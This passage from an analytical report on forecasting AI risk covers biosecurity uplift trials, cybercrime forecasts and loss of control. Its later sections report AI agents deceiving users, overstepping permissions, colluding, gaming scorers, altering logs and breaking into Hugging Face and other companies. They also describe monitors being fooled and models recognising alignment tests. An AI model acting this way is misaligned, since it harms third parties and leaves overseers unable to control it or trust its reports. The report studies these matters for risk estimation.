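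But wrong advice explains part of the laboratory result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They focused on a step done entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. Of the 60 people with AI who got that far, only 29 made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) went on to succeed in the lab. If everyone had chosen correctly and the same share had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the lab.

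Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

Other SecureBio researchers go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that some misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The trial partly supports this, since 6.6% of novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. But the novices had a working lab and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

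Righetti, who helped run the trial, thinks trials like it could underestimate how much AI helps people in practice. In a post for METR (2026), he notes that 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, although models can help diagnose a problem from a photograph. People might also need months to learn to use a model well, and other companies might build better tools around it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark.

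### Where the surveys and trials agree

For the second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 participants to predict the laboratory trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters were closest to the actual results, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

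Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass their tests and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. Anyone who estimates misuse risk from test scores alone could make both mistakes.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial with newer models found much larger effects.

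| What the forecaster supposes | Median yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | Both |
| Knows the 2025 trial's result | 0.2% | Second |
| A new trial finds 25% finish with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Second |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% | First |
| Half the participants succeed in a new trial | 1.3% | Second |
| AI matches a top virology team on a written test | 1.5% | First |
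| AI enables half of non-experts, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% | First |

Respondents to both surveys estimated that the risk would be about four times the baseline if half of novices could do the laboratory work. They therefore expected risk to rise proportionally less than ability. In the second survey, a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubles the risk. Similarly, the elevenfold increase in capable people raises it sevenfold in Righetti's model. These results aren't fully independent, because Williams worked on both surveys and Righetti worked on the first survey and the trial.

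For 2025 models, the trial supports an estimate close to the baseline. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. After seeing the result, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low, because Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to mistakes that newer models don't make.

### Cybercrime and attacks on computers

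Cyberattacks don't require manual skills that AI would have to teach, and AI agents can already carry out some attacks from start to finish. Cybercrime is also common enough that forecasters have yearly figures to work from. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In Wave 9 of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much Americans would report losing to cybercrime.

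| Reported US losses | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If AI progress is rapid, the experts see a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion in 2031. Many expect deception to drive the growth in losses, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalized messages. Some argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old systems and people who make mistakes.

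Cybercrime losses grew about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The median forecasts imply slower growth, about 22% a year if AI progress is rapid and about 14% if it is slow. If losses kept growing at the recent rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The panel may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but forecasters who think AI will make cybercrime worse would normally expect losses to grow faster than that.

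The panel expects rapid AI progress to raise reported losses by about half, but to multiply the chance of a global AI catastrophe by five. Reported losses mostly reflect the amount of ordinary crime, so they are a poor guide to rare attacks that do enormous damage. Estimating the risk from such attacks requires a model of how each kind works.

SaferAI has built nine. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from each type of attack as:

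attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raises each of the four terms by half, the expected damage is about five times as high. The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one worked, to avoid treating the steps as independent.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each number would change if AI could do each task. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model play five different experts. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range for the yearly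 damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than with almost no AI. It rose further in a hypothetical case where AI could do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

The human and simulated experts' estimates for the chance of success were within about 6% of each other on average. But the simulated experts' estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often much lower, by up to 70%. When the team combined the terms, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be over ten times as large as the simulated experts'. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. Murray and colleagues say that their results are illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

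A range that wide makes the models unsuitable for setting a legal limit today, but they do make disagreements more specific. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, aims to let an analyst say, for example, that above a given benchmark score, they are 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. A regulator could compare that estimate with the most damage it is willing to accept, and later evidence could show that the estimate was wrong. Few developers state anything so precise. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that OpenAI once proposed to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, then dropped the figure without a known explanation.

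The risk models also go out of date quickly because benchmarks become saturated. The AI systems used for the 2025 estimates were much weaker at attacking networks than Anthropic's Mythos models.

### Events with no precedent

All these methods start from past harm, so they are vulnerable to what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to expect future dangers to resemble past ones. Cybercrime records, for example, contain many frauds and ransomware payments but no attack that shut down a country's power supply for months.

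Nobody has records of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with AI's help, but researchers can break such an attack into steps and gather evidence on the steps. They can measure how often novices finish the laboratory work, and historians can count how often groups have tried. This method covers only attacks that someone has thought of.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a scenario-writing process that would identify attacks people haven't yet thought of. They recommend keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters who estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. The process can lower risk estimates as well as raise them, since some frightening ideas look implausible once someone spells them out.

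Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI changes too fast for loss records to predict next year's insurance claims, and suggest that insurers use test scores instead. They also warn that one flaw could affect most customers and cause many losses at once, because three companies' models account for over 80% of business use. They think ordinary insurance won't be enough for the largest disasters, including misuse of biological weapons, and propose special institutions with government support.

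Forecasters who use test scores instead of loss records need to know how those scores relate to real harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running human trials on some models, measuring how misuse uplift varies with benchmark scores, and using that relationship to predict the uplift from newer models. This would require many trials across several generations of models, but the largest public trial in hands-on biology covers only models from one summer.

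## Whether more capable agents are more likely to act against instructions

In misuse, a person intends the harm and AI supplies some of the skill. In a loss of control, the AI system itself takes the harmful action, so a forecaster has to estimate both what it could do and what it would do given the chance.

The capability trend shows only what agents are able to do. Expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the July 2026 one on Hugging Face (Barry, 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). But a benchmark that tells an agent to hack something can't show whether the agent would hack a company without being told to.

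For a given capability level, the estimate has three parts:

P(loss of control) = P(able) × P(tries | able) × P(not stopped | able and tries)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model raises the chance that agents can escape control from 10% to 80%. If the chance that they try stays at 5% and the chance that nobody stops them stays at 50%, the risk rises from 0.25% to 2%. If better training also cuts the chance of an attempt to 0.5%, the risk falls to 0.2%, despite the same increase in capability.

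### Means, motive and opportunity

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR investigated whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. In *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours discusses the findings under motive, opportunity and means.

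The agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies, and where progress was easy to verify they could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

The evidence on agents' motives was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR took these cases from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated each case by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and what the agent had done to hide this. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of misconduct or staged demonstrations. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent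 that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious Claude and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming, the way they could read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he did.

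METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### What happened in July

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

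OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test scored them. They had found a way early on to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and got full marks without attacking anyone.

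The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood their instructions and recognised the attack as out of scope. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that described the attack as clearly unethical and left. Another agent paused after recognising that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

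These figures show that conduct depends heavily on the situation, which a single figure for how often a model misbehaves would hide. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched joined the exchange of messages, but almost all of those already taking part when the attack began went along with it. The impossible tasks also mattered a lot. The 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

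The incident also exposed a weakness in METR's May verdict, which assumed that the company would investigate. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages later that month. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents were communicating again. OpenAI recognised its own part in the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

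OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs quickly once it understood what was happening, which fits METR's view that agents couldn't withstand a determined shutdown. But by then the agents had been in contact, on and off, for more than two months. An estimate of the chance that nobody stops an agent therefore has to include the chance that people see the signs and don't act.

The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. METR found that the AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the readers had lied. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the two things a forecaster would most like to know.

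### A takeover without the ambition

Christiano thinks the incident had most of the elements of a takeover attempt, but not the ambition. The agents first cheated to get a better score. They then gained unauthorized access, worked together, broke into another company, and took control of the OpenAI cluster that ran their evaluation.

Some of the agents seem to have been trying to help the group, not just pass their own tests. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. METR found agents that ran experiments for the others even though this put their own scores at risk.

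Other evidence points the opposite way. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, but wherever METR could see why, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Christiano's forecast depends on more capable agents going from gaming a scorer to resisting the people who run it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

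OpenAI's technical report only partly supports a common reply to this reading, which is that the models lacked ordinary alignment training, so their behaviour reveals little about the models that companies release. OpenAI describes the main model, which METR says powered about 95% of the agents, as an internal prototype that it trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended to release. The closest the report comes to confirming that the models lacked alignment training is a statement that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards (such as safety classifiers and model training)". It does not state that the main model had no alignment training, or which parts of the usual training it went without.

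METR's understanding was that the main model was not "helpful-only" (trained to comply without the usual refusals) and had not been built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI redacted some of what METR wrote about the model's training. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI switched off that model's filters for blocking hacking requests during these tests, but at least one of the models involved had the training OpenAI considers good enough for customers.

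The reply is stronger as a claim about safeguards. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffolding that customers get. This suggests that conduct, like ability, depends on the whole system and not just the weights. The experiments were preliminary, though, and OpenAI ran them on its own models.

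OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It improved the monitors after learning what happened in this incident, so they may be worse at catching behaviour nobody has seen before.

Such results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known control methods would have been enough. Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, arguing that if models keep improving, better safeguards won't prevent worse incidents unless developers also fix the training, which nobody knows how to do. They disagree about whether the people who build the safeguards can stay ahead of the models, and a test on this year's models can't settle that.

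### What the training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the main model and found that training had reinforced the behaviour behind the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in its testing set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. In rare cases, agents had also left each other messages during training. OpenAI thinks they were generalising from exercises that taught them to work together.

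Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspects that things went wrong mainly because the model was still in training when the trouble started. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that press coverage made the models sound like independent actors and hid the role of the people who had trained them. He points out that developers spent years making agents more persistent, better with computers and better at working together, and that the attack needed all of those skills.

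This makes the incident less mysterious but not much more reassuring, because customers want persistent agents and developers will keep training for persistence. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander accepts that the AI was in a sense only doing what it was told, since OpenAI had told it to solve the task, but he thinks people who say this miss the point that a misaligned AI went rogue. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

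Anthropic found a similar problem when it checked its own hacking tests after the attack, as Mowshowitz describes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Because of a miscommunication, agents had open internet access in 141,006 cases, and in three of them a model broke into real companies. An internal model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. In the other two cases, one of them involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model kept going.

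Three break-ins in 141,006 tests is about one in 47,000, so a company that ran a million similar tests could expect about 21. If the next model broke in one-fifth as often and the company ran ten times as many agents, the number would double. Incidents can therefore become more common even as models behave better. Counting incidents also understates the danger, because agents can influence each other and one incident can involve hundreds of them.

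### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good conduct to carry over to new ones. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that some good conduct carried over in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories of AI systems behaving well.

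Training a model directly on cases that resembled the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought that both kinds of training had worked.

The timing of the training also seems to matter. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added text that portrayed AI behaviour positively to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The benefit lasted through later training, and these models behaved better than models that got only the usual later training. Adding the text in the last 10% of the first stage gave most of the benefit. OpenAI now also plans to put more alignment material into this stage.

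Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less hopeful in December. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which show that some methods generalize on older models, because Lindsey describes what often happens when the company tries to shape its models. His statement is the better guide to how likely a frontier model is to behave well in a situation its developer didn't foresee, such as finding a thousand other agents when it should have been alone.

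### When models recognise the test

Most evidence that a model behaves well comes from tests, but METR reported in November 2026 that models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from other tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises an alignment test, passing is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a fifth of new models would misbehave seriously in real use, and a well-behaved model passes an alignment test 95% of the time. A misbehaving model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always if it does.

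| How often a misbehaving model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed would misbehave in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 5% |
| Half the time | 60% | 14% |
| 90% of the time | 92% | 19% |

A pass cuts the chance of misbehaviour from 20% to 5% in the top row but barely changes it in the bottom row. Recognising a test isn't misconduct, and a model that would have behaved well anyway may also do it, so a pass in the bottom row isn't evidence of misbehaviour, though it loses most of its value as reassurance. A failed test is still informative.

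The problem gets worse with capability, because a more capable model is probably better at recognising a test. When alignment scores improve from one model to the next, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's hundredfold reduction if the models recognised what that test was for.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested and misbehaved anyway. But the test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill, and the agents spent much of their effort working out what its scorer would reward. If future models also adapt to what they think each test rewards, they could look honest in alignment tests and still cheat in tests of ability. Evaluators would then learn more about a model's conduct by examining how it gets its answers on hard tasks than by testing its ethics. Evidence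 from real work is better still, and METR relied heavily on real incidents in its May report. Developers can also read a model's reasoning, as long as models still need to reason in ordinary language.

### How far conduct has changed with ability

The best evidence that agents' conduct worsens with capability comes from the training runs behind the main model in the attack. As one run went on, agents probed off-limits systems increasingly often. They contacted each other without permission at about the same overall rate, but the more serious cases rose sharply. The model was presumably becoming more capable at the same time. But it was also being rewarded for this behaviour, so the trend may reflect what OpenAI's training taught it rather than the effect of greater capability.

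OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange when they had harder tasks and larger reasoning budgets. The newsletter Interconnects AI similarly argues that very persistent models seem more likely to hack. More capable agents will get harder and longer tasks, so they will more often face the kinds of situations where agents have behaved badly. This could make misconduct more common even if a new model behaves as well as the last one in any given situation.

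A writer for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further and claims that such behaviour "scales with competence". The writer cites AISI's finding that every frontier model it tested cheated in hacking evaluations. That finding shows that cheating is widespread, but showing that it increases with ability would require comparing stronger and weaker models on the same tasks.

More capable agents can do more harm when they behave badly. A weak agent that cheats might look up an answer online, whereas the agents in July broke into a company. Nobody has shown that the July agents were more likely to cheat than earlier models, and the experiments at Anthropic show that training can reduce misconduct, at least in older models and on some tests. On the public evidence, a forecaster has no good reason to assume that the chance of an agent trying to escape control rises steeply with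 capability, or that it falls. Estimates of that chance should span a wide range, and a wider one for models further from today's.

METR says that it could regularly repeat its assessment of a whole company's models. If it gave each new generation the same kinds of hard, ordinary-looking tasks under the same safeguards and counted how often agents overstepped, forecasters could compare the trend in overstepping with the trend in capability.
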